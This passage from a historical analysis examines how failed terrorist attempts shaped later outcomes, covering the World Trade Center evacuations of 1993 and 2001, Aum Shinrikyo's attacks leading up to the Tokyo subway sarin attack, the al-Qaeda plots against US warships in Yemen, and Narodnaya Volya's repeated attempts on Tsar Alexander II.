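Mohammed's escape from Qatar is the other point that doesn't depend on hindsight. American prosecutors had charged him over the Manila plot and knew where he lived. Arresting him in January 1996 would have kept him from the meeting with bin Laden a few months later. Al-Qaeda might still have developed a similar plan, since its operations chief had reportedly studied hijackings on his own. But he was thinking of blowing up the planes in flight and had not yet considered using them to hit other targets.

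### Did the bombing make the towers easier to escape from?

The Port Authority, which owned the World Trade Center, also learned from the 1993 bombing. It didn't need to know who would attack next, or how, because people have to get out of a burning building whatever started the fire. Its response was therefore more like the sprinklers in the warehouse than the steel door.

The 1993 evacuation went badly. Averill, Mileti and colleagues (2005), in *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, investigated the 1993 and 2001 evacuations for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. The 1993 bomb had disabled the emergency communications, so nobody could tell the occupants what to do. Smoke rose through the stairwells and lift shafts, and the emergency lighting on the stairs failed completely within about an hour and a quarter. People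 from the upper floors took between an hour and a half and three hours to get out. It took nearly four hours to clear the office floors and about eight to free the last people from the lifts.

The Port Authority then spent $250 million on repairs and safety improvements. Workers put luminous paint on the handrails and stairs, installed brighter exit signs, and gave the stairwell lights several power sources, with batteries in every other fitting. They added new exit corridors at ground level, a more robust alarm system and fire command stations in the lobbies. Managers trained and equipped fire wardens, held drills with the fire department and offered tenants evacuation chairs for people who couldn't manage the stairs. Modernisation of the lifts was only half complete in September 2001.

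On September 11 about 87% of the people in the towers escaped, including more than 99% of those below the floors that the aircraft hit. The towers were less than half full, so the improvements made after the 1993 bombing may not be the only reason so many people escaped.

| | 1993 | 2001, North Tower | 2001, South Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inside | About 50,000 in the two towers | About 8,900 | About 8,500 |
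| Time | Nearly 4 hours to clear the office floors | 102 minutes from impact to collapse | 73 minutes from the first impact (on the North Tower) to collapse |
| Average number leaving per minute | Roughly 110 per tower | 73 | 108 |

The 1993 rate in the table is this report's rough calculation from the estimated number of people and the time they took to leave. If each tower held only 20,000 people, which the Port Authority later thought was about the maximum, the rate drops to about 90. Either way, people left the North Tower no faster in 2001 than in 1993, which suggests that the 2001 evacuation took less time mainly because there were fewer people to evacuate. The improvements may still have helped, since the aircraft had knocked out nearly all of the North Tower's lifts and the 2001 average includes a slow final stretch when few people were still coming down.

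Averill and colleagues reached a similar result with computer models. They estimated that a completely full North Tower, with 25,500 workers and visitors, would have needed more than four hours to empty under the conditions of September 11, slightly longer than the evacuation in 1993 took. If each tower had held about 20,000 people, and the impacts and collapses had happened at the same times, around 14,000 people might have died. About 7,700 of them would have been trapped above the impact, and nearly 7,000 would still have been on their way down. In reality, the investigators could place only 118 of the dead below the floors of impact. The figures are rough because the models had never been validated for buildings of this height. But by this estimate, an attack later in the day could have killed thousands more despite everything the Port Authority had done.

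None of the simulations modelled the evacuation without the improvements, so there is no comparable figure for the lives they saved. When survivors were asked what had helped them, they most often mentioned their colleagues, the emergency services and the luminous markings on the stairs. The drills had a more limited effect. Two-thirds of the survivors had taken part in one in the previous year, and nearly all of them had learned where the nearest stairwell was. But just over half of all survivors had never used a stairwell in the building before, according to NIST's *Federal Building and Fire Safety Investigation of the World Trade Center Disaster* (2005), because city law barred managers from requiring them to practise on the stairs.

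Communications failed again in the North Tower, where staff at the fire command station repeatedly tried to order an evacuation but occupants heard nothing because the crash had damaged the equipment. In the South Tower the loudspeakers worked, but at 9:00 a.m., three minutes before the second aircraft struck, an announcement told people to return to their offices. Many had already left or ignored the announcement. About three-quarters of the people above the 78th floor had got below that floor before the impact, and Averill and colleagues estimate that leaving without instructions, together with using the lifts, saved roughly 3,000 lives in that tower.

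Some of these people acted on what they remembered from 1993. One survivor from the South Tower said they had learned from the earlier bombing not to trust the Port Authority's announcements, and might otherwise have stayed put. But a survivor from the North Tower, who had also been there in 1993, stayed longer on their floor, waiting for somebody to give directions. Only 16% of the survivors had been through the first evacuation, so memories of it can't explain why most people in the South Tower left early.

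Neither experience of the 1993 bombing nor luminous paint helped people above the impact in the North Tower. After 1993 the Port Authority had improved the lighting and signs but had left the three stairwells where they were. On the floors the aircraft hit, the stairwells were only about 70 feet apart, and the crash destroyed all of them. Nobody above the 91st floor escaped. In the South Tower, the stairwells were up to 200 feet apart on the floors that were hit. One remained passable for a time, and 18 people used it to get out.

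## What happens when nobody recognises the failed attempt? Aum Shinrikyo and the USS Cole

News of the World Trade Center bombing in February 1993 spread through New York within minutes, but an attack in Tokyo that June went unrecognised. Members of the religious group Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax over a neighbourhood, and residents complained about the smell. In March 1995 the group released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000.

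Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, founded Aum as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* describes a gradual slide into violence. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body secretly burned. Members then killed the dead man's best friend, who wanted to leave. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families of Aum members, along with his wife and baby son. The family disappeared, and an Aum badge turned up in their home, but the police made no arrests. So there was some reason to suspect Aum of violence before it attempted any mass killing.

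### The attacks of 1990 to 1993

In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars campaigning for seats in the Japanese parliament and won hardly any votes. Asahara then ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, a poison that bacteria produce. Early that year they released what they had made near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing.

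It is hard to blame the police for this. The night watchman in the warehouse example had a scorched door to look at, but in 1990 there were no victims, no damage and no claim of responsibility, and the liquid was probably harmless. The Americans, whose bases were among the targets, knew no more. After the subway attack, a senior US law enforcement official told staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that Aum "weren't on our radar screen" (*Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, 1995).

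The police did interrupt the programme that autumn, when they arrested three Aum leaders for buying land fraudulently. They did not know that the group was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. According to one senior member, Aum's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. The group did not revive the biological programme until 1992.

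The anthrax attack of June 1993 left more for people to notice. About 100 residents of Tokyo's Koto ward complained of noxious fumes from a building that seemed to belong to Aum. A jelly-like substance had fallen around it, and some birds and pets reportedly died, though perhaps from other causes. The police visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack, almost two years later. The anthrax was probably a harmless strain, so a prompt test might have puzzled the police as much as alarmed them. But a religious group would have had difficulty explaining why it was spraying any kind of anthrax over its neighbours.

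Another sign came from Australia, where two Aum members pleaded guilty in Perth in September 1993 to carrying dangerous chemicals on an aircraft. Investigators learned only later that the group had tested sarin on sheep at a remote Australian ranch that year. Takashi Kakimi, who took over the Criminal Affairs Bureau of Japan's National Police Agency that September, told The Japan Times (2025), "At that time, we did not recognize the group as a dangerous organization." The police then knew of no biological attacks by Aum, but a newspaper investigation cited by the Council on Foreign Relations counted at least nine, all of them failures.

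### Who knew what after Matsumoto?

Aum had more success with sarin. According to Japan's Ministry of Justice, its members used it in May 1994 to poison a lawyer who was helping the group's victims, but he survived. On the night of 27 June they released it in Matsumoto, a city about 100 miles west of Tokyo. They were trying to stop three judges from ruling against Aum in a land dispute. All three fell ill but survived, and the court postponed its decision. The gas killed seven other people, and an eighth died years later. Aum's chief chemist later told the police that Matsumoto had also been a test run.

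This time nobody could overlook the attack, but the police suspected the wrong man. Yoshiyuki Kono, who lived close to the judges and was the first to report the gas, kept chemicals at home. The police thought he had accidentally released the gas while mixing weedkiller. This was impossible, because none of the compounds in his house could have produced the effects. Witnesses had also seen people releasing some kind of gas from a vehicle, and investigators found traces of sarin near that spot.

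The evidence against Aum then came in piece by piece.

| When the information emerged | What it was | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 July 1994 | The Matsumoto poison was sarin | The Nagano police laboratory |
| 9 July | A strange odour near Aum's compound in Yamanashi, where plants had died | Police called to the scene, whom Aum refused to let in |
| By early August | An Aum affiliate had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin, and one of the victims was a judge in a case about Aum | The Nagano police |
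| Around August | An Aum newsletter printed before the Matsumoto attack mentioned sarin | The Kanagawa police, who were investigating the Sakamoto disappearance |
| End of September | The complaint about fumes and dead plants in Yamanashi reached the national level | The National Police Agency, informed by the Kanagawa police |
| 16 November | There were traces of sarin in the soil near the compound | The National Police Agency's laboratory |
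| 1 January 1995 | The soil result appeared on a newspaper's front page | Anyone who read the *Yomiuri Shimbun* |

Most of these details come from *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of Kakimi's 2025 book about the investigation. The reviewer, a former tabloid reporter, complains that the prefectural forces worked without talking to each other. For example, police visited the compound in July, but the National Police Agency heard about the complaint over fumes more than two months later, and from another prefecture's police.

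Still, the police did partly connect Matsumoto to Aum, although The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) states that they failed to. Within about six weeks, the Nagano police had evidence of both a motive and a supply of chemicals. Kakimi says the agency realised how dangerous Aum was at around the same time. *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?* (Schreiber, 2026) recounts that in October a Nagano detective posed as a hiker picking wild vegetables in order to collect soil near the compound. By the middle of November, 124 days before the subway attack, the police had recognised the Matsumoto attack and had good reason to think they knew who was behind it.

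### Why did the police take so long to raid Aum?

The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to 'go on the offensive'* (2025), based on interviews with Kakimi, gives the dates of the police planning. On 25 November 1994, nine days after the soil result, his bureau drew up a plan to send 600 investigators into Aum's facilities within two or three months. On 15 December senior officials discussed the plan for an hour and decided that a search was premature. In late February they settled on a search in early March with about 3,000 investigators. On 17 March they in effect chose 22 March, but two days later they were still arguing about the arrangements. Kakimi intended to finalise them on 20 March, but that morning Aum members released sarin on five subway trains.

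Many accounts attribute the delay to caution about religion. The National Academies' *International Case Studies* (2024) concludes that the police held back largely because Japanese law protected the activities and doctrine of registered religious groups from investigation. Aum was also litigious, and Schreiber reports that it started more than 60 lawsuits within 18 months of its recognition as a religious body in 1989. But the Asahi and the review of Kakimi's book report that his reasons were practical. The police lacked the evidence to arrest suspects in the kidnapping cases on which they wanted to base the search. They feared for their officers' lives and needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. The Tokyo police had the people and equipment for a large raid, but they had no jurisdiction because Aum had committed no known crime in the capital.

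Kakimi has an obvious interest in blaming logistics rather than timidity, although he also admits to "indecision" and says he feels responsible for it. Aum's religious status may help to explain why complaints about kidnapping and assault led nowhere from 1989 onwards. It explains less about the winter of 1994–95, when the police had already decided in principle to search a religious group's premises and were arguing about when.

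Japanese law also had no specific ban on making poison gas, as the journalist David Ignatius points out in a column quoted by Wittes (2011) in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*. Releasing it on judges was certainly a crime, but traces in the soil didn't prove that anyone at the compound had done so. The police therefore planned to use the confinement of a former nurse as grounds to enter. On 28 February 1995 Aum members kidnapped an employee of a notary's office in Tokyo, whom they then killed. The case finally brought in the Tokyo police.

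While the police were preparing a raid, Aum found out about it. Six of its followers were serving in the Tokyo police, and one of them may have tipped it off. Aum may also have learned of the raid from a weekly magazine, which on 16 March quoted an unnamed security official as saying that a major raid was likely by early May. According to the Senate staff, the Japanese police had evidence that Aum's leaders planned the subway attack after hearing of the raid, hoping to disrupt the investigation and gain time to flee or destroy evidence.

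If the main aim was to prevent the planned police raid, the subway attack was itself a failed attempt, because the police raided Aum two days later anyway. The attack also killed far fewer people than it might have. Chemical weapons experts told the Senate staff that tens of thousands could have died if Aum had not made mistakes. Still, the police's long preparation for the raid had warned Aum while leaving it able to attack first.

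Kakimi himself says that the police could have searched before completing their investigations, but it is unclear how Aum would have responded. It had reacted to police attention in different ways. In 1990 it dismantled its facilities. In July 1994, after officers came to the compound about the odour, it apparently destroyed the vehicle it had used in Matsumoto. The Senate staff suggest that losing this vehicle influenced the choice of target and method the following March. The July visit, which ended at the gate, may therefore have reduced the death toll, but it may also have led Aum to target the subway. A raid in December might have ended the programme or provoked a hurried attack. The risk of provoking an attack seems more acceptable in hindsight only because Aum attacked anyway.

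Some people did expect another attack. In January 1995 Kyle Olson, an American terrorism specialist, wrote in a Japanese magazine that Matsumoto had been a rehearsal, and warned that the Tokyo subway was vulnerable to gas. He did not name the attackers. Kakimi's agency knew whom to suspect but, he says, "didn't expect an attack". The police could have read Olson's warning, since the magazine was on public sale. Olson had taken the third of the five steps without the second, while the police had taken the second but not fully the third.

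Even the medical lessons of Matsumoto had not reached Tokyo, where paramedics and hospital doctors did not recognise nerve gas poisoning at first. The police laboratory identified sarin by 11 a.m. but didn't tell the hospitals, which found out from television, according to the National Academies. Nobuo Yanagisawa, a doctor who had treated the Matsumoto victims, recognised the symptoms while watching the news and contacted the Tokyo hospitals himself.

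### Were the failures a warning or a reassurance?

For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the group. In their summary, which Wittes reprints, they credit Aum with "impressive persistence" despite its bizarre ideas and many operational failures. One member fell into a tank that was supposed to contain botulinum bacteria and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The group could have taken this as evidence that its toxin didn't work, but it continued. "It's striking that they kept coming back to this," Danzig said at the report's launch (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). He and his colleagues conclude that when terrorists pursue such weapons, their failures may be more a warning than a comfort.

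Bleek reaches much the same conclusion, that failed attacks may be early signs of more successful ones. He adds that the lack of consequences for its earlier crimes emboldened Aum. Japanese experts similarly told the Senate staff that years of official inaction had given the group a "delusion of invincibility". But Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's research, so his agreement is not independent confirmation. Both accounts also depend heavily on what prisoners, some of them on death row, remembered or chose to say more than a decade later.

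Bleek reports that Asahara concluded from his followers' failures with biological weapons that the Americans had exaggerated the danger of these weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time. Aum then switched to chemical weapons, but it had already been building a chemical plant in 1990, and Bleek describes the chemical work as running in parallel with the biological work before replacing it. The biological failures probably shifted effort towards a chemical programme that already existed.

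Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, draws a more reassuring lesson. Aum had money, motivation and dedicated staff, but still could not make a biological weapon capable of causing mass casualties. He takes this as evidence that such attacks are much harder than many people had claimed, and suggests that a paranoid, fantasy-prone group is badly suited to the scientific judgement they require. *Aum Shinrikyo's efforts to produce biological weapons* goes further and argues that every reported biological effort either failed or never existed, and that misinformation about these efforts had spread widely.

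The two sides hardly disagree about biological weapons. Danzig and colleagues also call the biological programme a failure, and Bleek thinks that several further obstacles would have stopped it even if Aum had overcome the first. The two sides differ over what a defender should infer. Rosenau's evidence is about a type of weapon, while Danzig's is about a group that wanted to kill large numbers of people and had more than one way to try. Someone who had known about every failure up to 1993 could have correctly concluded that Aum was very bad at biology, but would have been wrong to conclude that it was harmless. Rosenau does not make that mistake, since he also proposes developing indicators, based on Aum's attempts, that would help the authorities spot such groups.

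Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, where one chamber eventually "turns out to be loaded". A group with a one-in-four chance of success in each attack would still fail nine times in a row in about one case out of 13 (0.75⁹ ≈ 0.075), so nine failures do not prove that the tenth attempt will fail. But this calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, and Aum's probably were not. If its material was harmless, repeating the attack would have changed nothing. Aum became dangerous by switching to a different weapon.

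Persistence did not guarantee success either. After March 1995 the police carried out more than 500 raids and arrested nearly 400 followers by early September. In May Aum members still tried to release cyanide gas at Shinjuku, one of Tokyo's busiest stations, but somebody found the device before it gave off any gas. Another attempt in July used four devices in station toilets, none of which worked. By then Aum had lost most of its leaders and people were watching for it, but the July devices failed on their own, so the police were not the only reason the attacks failed.

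### USS The Sullivans and USS Cole

The al-Qaeda attacks on American warships in Yemen are a simpler case, because the attackers hardly changed their plan. The 9/11 Commission identifies Abd al Rahim al Nashiri as the organiser. In late 1998 he proposed attacking an American vessel, and bin Laden approved and later provided money. Nashiri had trouble finding US naval ships off Yemen's western coast, so bin Laden reportedly told him to look at the port of Aden in the south. In January 2000 the plotters tried and failed to attack USS The Sullivans. The Americans did not notice, and in October the plotters bombed the USS Cole.

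About nine months passed between the failed attack on USS The Sullivans and the bombing of the Cole, roughly the same as between the Matsumoto and Tokyo subway attacks. The Japanese police spent those months collecting evidence and arguing about a raid, while the US Navy didn't know there was anything to prepare for. If the Navy had known the target and the general method, it could have temporarily kept its ships out of Aden or guarded them more closely there, even without knowing Nashiri's name.

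Nashiri might then have chosen another port or another kind of target. But he would have had to start looking again, and it had already taken him more than a year to get from the proposal to the first attempt. By his own account, he later delayed another attack because of security concerns. Pressure slowed him but did not stop him from organising the bombing of a French tanker. He was captured a month after that bombing, in November 2002, before he could carry out his plans for further attacks in the Persian Gulf.

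### What does an unseen failure give each side?

When nobody recognises a failed attempt, the attackers keep almost everything, because nobody arrests their members, guards the target or looks for their suppliers. If the plan was sound and only the execution went wrong, as with the ships, they can repeat it against defenders who are no better prepared. If the weapon was useless, they have time to find another. Aum continued this way for about five years, although the arrests of 1990 show that an attacker with something to hide may interrupt its own work because of an unrelated police matter.

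Attackers get no publicity from a failure that nobody notices. Ramzi Yousef's fame after the 1993 bombing helped his uncle get a meeting with bin Laden. The failed attack on USS The Sullivans did nothing comparable for Nashiri, who gained his standing in al-Qaeda from the Cole bombing. A small group that needs outside money or recruits may therefore gain less from a failure that goes unnoticed. Aum already had money and scientists, so going unnoticed suited it.

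When nobody recognises a failed attempt, defenders get no warning and the record they rely on becomes misleading. A quiet period can mean that nobody is attacking or that every attack so far has failed, and outsiders can't tell which. In September 1993, a police analyst who judged Aum by its known attacks would have found a litigious religious group with some unpleasant complaints against it. Danzig and colleagues accept that assessing Aum's intentions and abilities at the time would have been very difficult, and that even a correct but partial understanding might have misled people.

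Unseen failures sometimes leave evidence that defenders can still use. Aum's first attacks left nothing that anyone was likely to find, but the police already had samples from the 1993 attack and only needed to test them. Most complaints about smells have ordinary causes, such as a blocked drain or a careless factory, and the police would not have enough chemists to treat each one as terrorism. But it would have been reasonable to prioritise the 1993 smell, because about 100 people complained about it and it came from the premises of a group already under suspicion over a missing family.

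## Why did repeated failed attempts not save Tsar Alexander II?

Aum's first attacks left almost nothing to notice, whereas the people who tried to kill Tsar Alexander II of Russia fired pistols at him in public and blew up part of his palace. From November 1879 the government also knew that an organised group was behind the attacks and intended to continue, because the group announced this in a proclamation. The group was Narodnaya Volya ("People's Will"), a party of revolutionary socialists founded that summer. Some members hoped that the tsar's death would set off an uprising, and others that it would frighten the government into reform. The group killed him in St Petersburg on 1 March 1881.

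Dates below follow the Old Style calendar that Russia then used, which was 12 days behind the Western one. Most details of Narodnaya Volya's plots come from Yarmolinsky's *Road to Revolution*, a history of Russian radicalism.

| Date | Attempt | Result | What the state did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 1866 | Dmitry Karakozov shot at the tsar outside a St Petersburg park | Missed | Hanged him, looked for a vast conspiracy and began to pass emergency laws |
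| 25 May 1867 | Antoni Berezowski, a Polish exile, tried to kill him in Paris | Failed | Left the case to the French courts |
| 2 April 1879 | Alexander Soloviev fired at him in St Petersburg | Missed | Hanged him and gave governors-general emergency powers |
| Autumn 1879 | Narodnaya Volya dug under the railway at Odessa | Gave up when the tsar changed his route | Nothing |
| 18 November 1879 | It mined the railway at Alexandrovsk | The mine did not explode | Nothing at the time |
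| 19 November 1879 | It mined the railway near Moscow | Wrecked the wrong train, hurting nobody | Put the tsar under armed escort and, after an arrest, tightened security at the palace |
| 5 February 1880 | It blew up part of the Winter Palace | Killed 11 people, but not the tsar | Set up a commission under Count Loris-Melikov and later closed the old political police |
| May 1880 | It began a tunnel under a street in Odessa | Gave up when the tsar did not come | Nothing, as the police never knew |
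| 17 August 1880 | It put dynamite under a bridge in St Petersburg | Nobody set it off | Nothing, as the police never knew |
| 1 March 1881 | It laid a mine and threw two bombs in St Petersburg | Killed the tsar | See below |

The number of failures depends on what counts as an attempt. If somebody has to pull a trigger or close a circuit, there were six before the successful one. If an attempt begins when plotters start gathering weapons or seeking access, there were nine, or ten with Solomon Wittenberg, a former engineering student whom the authorities hanged for planning to mine Odessa harbour in 1878. The police noticed every attack in which a gun fired or a bomb exploded, but they missed at least two of the others, and that affected how safe they felt in 1880.

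### The lone attackers

Karakozov belonged to a revolutionary circle in Moscow led by his cousin, but he was the only one who fired. Verhoeven relates in *The Odd Man Karakozov* that investigators inferred from what they found in his pockets a conspiracy that stretched across the Russian empire and the rest of Europe. They took the third of the five steps too eagerly, reading one man's attack as part of a huge continuing threat, and then no Russian shot at the tsar for 13 years. Berezowski's attack a year after Karakozov's had a separate cause, since he had fought as a teenager in the Polish revolt of 1863 and wanted to free Poland.

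According to Waldmann's (2009) review of her book, Verhoeven argues that terrorism began with Karakozov's failure rather than with Narodnaya Volya's campaign about 15 years later. If she is right, the failed shot mattered later as an idea that other people could take up, and hanging Karakozov couldn't prevent that.

Soloviev also acted alone in 1879, but more people knew of his plan. He told Alexander Mikhailov, a leading member of the revolutionary society Land and Liberty, what he intended to do. Some members wanted to stop him, but Mikhailov told them it was useless to argue. The society split that summer, partly over terrorism, and Mikhailov's side became Narodnaya Volya.

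After Soloviev's attack, the government gave governors-general in the main trouble spots power to arrest and exile people and to have civilians tried in military courts. This made punishment easier, but the police were already good at punishing people and bad at finding conspirators. *Security Policing in Late Imperial Russia* (Lauchlan, 2005) describes gendarmes in blue uniforms and white gloves whose founding instructions of 1826 had rejected undercover work as dishonourable. Their training hardly taught them to tell a harmless freethinker from a dangerous radical. In 1874 they had made mass arrests of young people who were agitating peacefully among the peasants, and Lauchlan holds this repression substantially to blame for the turn to conspiracy and terror.

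The new powers had a similar effect. According to Yarmolinsky, the repression after Soloviev's attack did anything but discourage the idea of killing the tsar. The revolutionaries dropped their plan to kill the governors-general for this more ambitious one, and in late August 1879 Narodnaya Volya's Executive Committee sentenced Alexander to death.

### The railway and the palace

The Executive Committee's first plan was to blow up the tsar's train as he returned from the Crimea that autumn. It prepared mines at three places in case one failed. The tsar never came to Odessa, because the sea was rough and he was a poor sailor. Andrei Zhelyabov, a leading member of the committee, posed at Alexandrovsk as a merchant who wanted to open a tannery. He closed the circuit as the train passed over his mine, but nothing happened. He and his helpers checked the wiring immediately but never found out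 why the mine had failed.

The next night, a team in a Moscow suburb used a tunnel they had dug from a nearby house to blow up a train. The tsar always travelled with two trains, one for himself and one for his retinue, and secretly switched between them. The plotters let the first train pass because they thought it carried the retinue, but officials had sent the tsar's train ahead at the last moment. He survived partly through good protection and partly through luck. When the police entered the house, a candle was still burning, but the plotters had gone.

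The police then found an unusually precise warning. In late November they arrested Alexander Kvyatkovsky, another committee member, and found two plans of the Winter Palace among his papers, with a red cross on the tsar's dining room. Officials searched the palace, put guards on the entrances, screened the maintenance staff and moved a gendarme into the basement where the carpenters slept.

One of these carpenters was Stepan Khalturin, who had taken the job in September and was smuggling in dynamite a little at a time. This was easy while the tsar was away, because guards watched the front doors but left the back doors open day and night. The new measures made it harder but did not stop him, since he was already inside and everybody liked him. The gendarme in the basement even hoped Khalturin would marry his daughter. By February Khalturin had about 100 pounds of dynamite in his clothes chest.

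The explosion on 5 February killed 11 people, wounded 56 and destroyed the guardroom directly above the basement. The dining room, one floor higher, suffered only a cracked wall and a sagging floor. Alexander was on his way to meet a guest at the time, and Narodnaya Volya blamed the failure on his being late for dinner. Yarmolinsky thinks Alexander would have been unharmed even at the table. So the plotters botched the attempt, and the defenders had not stopped it even though they knew which room was the target.

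### Why did the government relax in 1880?

A few days after the explosion, the tsar gave Count Mikhail Loris-Melikov, a general, almost unlimited authority as head of a Supreme Commission for the maintenance of order. Loris-Melikov combined repression with concessions, hoping to separate the revolutionaries from everyone else. He wanted more efficient police, but he also relaxed censorship, freed some exiles and repealed security rules that annoyed the public without hampering terrorists.

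The attacks seemed to stop, but Narodnaya Volya had tried twice more. In Odessa, a couple posing as grocers began a tunnel from their shop, and in St Petersburg, Zhelyabov's team sank 250 pounds of dynamite under a bridge. By one account, the bridge plot failed because the man who was to help Zhelyabov had no watch and came late. By the end of the summer the government was confident enough to dissolve the commission, and the London *Times* reported that Loris-Melikov had crushed the revolutionaries' morale, if not yet their strength. The government was judging its policy by a period that seemed quiet partly because plots it didn't know about had failed.

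Still, the policy may have had some effect. Yarmolinsky calls the bridge plot half-hearted and thinks the committee may have held back afterwards to see whether real reforms would come. This pause ended in November 1880, when the authorities hanged two terrorists, including Kvyatkovsky. Meanwhile, Loris-Melikov proposed that elected delegates advise on new laws. The tsar approved the plan in principle in February 1881, and on the day he died he approved the text announcing it.

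Loris-Melikov also had the Third Section, the old political police, abolished in 1880. It had answered directly to the tsar and stood, as he put it, "outside and above the law". Its work passed to a police department in the Interior Ministry, which Yarmolinsky regards as little more than a change of name. Lauchlan gives the reform more weight because it cut the political police off from the court and was meant to rein in their arbitrary powers. Neither account suggests that the reform made the police much better at catching terrorists in the following six months, and it left the terrorists' spy in place.

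### How did Narodnaya Volya survive its failures?

Nikolai Kletochnikov had joined the police to inform the revolutionaries, and he was most useful to them when other people talked to the police. In November 1879 the police arrested Grigory Goldenberg at a railway station with a suitcase full of dynamite. Interrogators persuaded him that a full confession would bring peace between the two sides and a constitution for Russia. In the spring of 1880 he gave them names, addresses, descriptions and an account of the attempts he knew about. Kletochnikov passed on what Goldenberg had said, so the committee could limit some of the damage. Goldenberg realised that the police had tricked him, and killed himself in July.

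The group was also small, with about 30 people on its Executive Committee in early 1881, according to the Saint Petersburg Encyclopaedia's entry *Narodnaya Volya*. Each plot had its own team, often lodging in a house or shop that two members ran as a married couple. Khalturin worked in the palace alone, with one contact on the committee. When the police arrested that contact, Zhelyabov took over the role. After the three railway mines failed, the committee was almost intact, and its explosives expert, Nikolai Kibalchich, was still free.

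But the teams shared members. Sofya Perovskaya helped run the house near Moscow, then the grocery in Odessa, and finally the attack that killed the tsar. The woman who had posed as Zhelyabov's wife at Alexandrovsk later kept the cheese shop in St Petersburg. This let the group keep its experienced people, but one prisoner who talked could expose several plots. The mine at Alexandrovsk harmed nobody, but Ivan Okladsky, a carpenter who had helped Zhelyabov lay it, became a police informer after his arrest and eventually helped to destroy the group.

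By the winter of 1880–81 these disclosures were having an effect. The police arrested Mikhailov in November, when he went to collect photographs of the two hanged men from a studio whose owner was a secret agent. They arrested Kletochnikov in early February. Zhelyabov said that the party was using up its capital. It needed only one attempt to succeed, but it was running out of people to carry out more.

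### The last two days

For the final plan, a couple calling themselves Kobozev opened a cheese shop in January on Malaya Sadovaya, a street along which the tsar often drove to a Sunday parade. Their comrades dug a tunnel from the shop to lay a mine under the middle of the road. If the mine missed him, four men would attack with hand bombs, and if they failed, Zhelyabov would attack with a pistol and a dagger.

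On the evening of 27 February the police arrested Zhelyabov. The next day officers visited the cheese shop under the pretence of a sanitary inspection, because neighbours or police had noticed that too many young men came there at night. Earth from the tunnel was in a barrel, in a tub, under the sofa and in heaps covered with straw and matting, but the officers searched so carelessly that they found nothing. This was the last good chance to foil the plot, and it required only a more careful search, not a new law or commission.

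That afternoon the remaining committee members met. Their leader was in prison, the police were evidently watching the shop, the mine had no explosive in it and no bombs were ready. They decided to attack the next day. Pressure from the police brought the attack forward, much as the prospect of a raid hurried Aum into the subway attack. Kibalchich and others worked for 15 hours and finished four bombs by morning.

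The arrest had the opposite effect on the defenders. The chief of police told his men that they had only two or three more conspirators to seize. Loris-Melikov had heard rumours of another attack and begged the tsar to stay at home, but Alexander argued that the terrorists must have given up now that they had lost their leader.

Some precautions did work. The tsar never named his route until the last moment, and his wife distrusted the cheese shop, even though Loris-Melikov had assured her the police had found nothing there. The tsar promised her he would avoid the street, so the mine there never went off. But Perovskaya, who had taken over from Zhelyabov, saw which way he went and signalled to the bombers to wait for him beside a canal. One of the four had lost his nerve and gone home. The tsar stopped to visit a cousin, which gave the other three time to walk there, and none of the police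 along the route questioned them about their parcels.

The first bomb damaged the carriage and fatally injured two people, but the tsar had only a slight cut on his hand. The police colonel escorting him twice urged him to leave in a sleigh. Alexander stayed for five or six minutes because he wanted to see the man who had thrown the bomb, and then the hole it had made. The second bomber, who was leaning on the railing a few steps away, then fatally wounded him with another bomb. The third bomber, Ivan Yemelyanov, still had his own bomb under his arm when he hurried over after the second explosion and helped lift the dying tsar into the sleigh.

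Even on the last day, the first bomb was a failed attempt, and the tsar treated it as the end of the danger. Closing one street had protected him against the mine, but the plotters had already prepared bombs as a substitute and needed only about an hour to switch to them. He would have avoided both the mine and the bombs if he had stopped going to the same parade every Sunday. His advisers could see this, but staying away would have hurt him politically. After the Moscow explosion, he had ridden in a guarded carriage for a few dozen yards that he used to walk in full view, and people in the crowd whispered that he looked like a prisoner.

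### Did the state learn only from the success?

The new tsar, Alexander III, moved to a palace at Gatchina, outside the capital, and made no public appearance until April, precautions his father had refused to take. In this respect, the state learned only after an attempt had succeeded.

The security statute that the government issued in August 1881, after the assassination, came largely from the response to earlier attacks. It gave officials wide powers to search, detain and banish people without trial, and Yarmolinsky quotes a historian who called it a charter of liberties for the police against the citizens. But it mostly codified the emergency powers of the late 1870s and in many respects limited them. The merger of the political police into the Interior Ministry had also begun before the assassination. Daly, in *Autocracy under Siege*, accordingly starts his history of the security police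 with Karakozov's shot in 1866. He also disputes their fearsome reputation, finding them fairly small, law-abiding and humane on the eve of the 1905 revolution, given the opposition they faced.

The biggest change after 1881 was in detective work. Special security sections in St Petersburg, Moscow and Warsaw followed suspects and recruited informers, usually from among the radicals they had arrested. Georgy Sudeikin, who ran the secret police in the capital, told prisoners that he shared the revolutionaries' aims and disliked only their methods. In late 1882 he won over Sergei Degayev, a member of the group's inner core, and through him caught Vera Figner, the last Executive Committee member still free in Russia. The method was risky, and Degayev took part in Sudeikin's murder a year later. Interrogators had used a less deliberate version of it on Goldenberg in 1880. The police had learned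 the method from the failed attempts, but too late to save Alexander II.

If the inspectors had found the tunnel on 28 February, historians might now describe Narodnaya Volya as a group the police defeated after a year of patient work. The assassination gave the police a valuable prisoner in Nikolai Rysakov, the first bomber, who began informing on his comrades the next day. With his help and that of earlier informers, the police arrested nearly 50 people in March alone.

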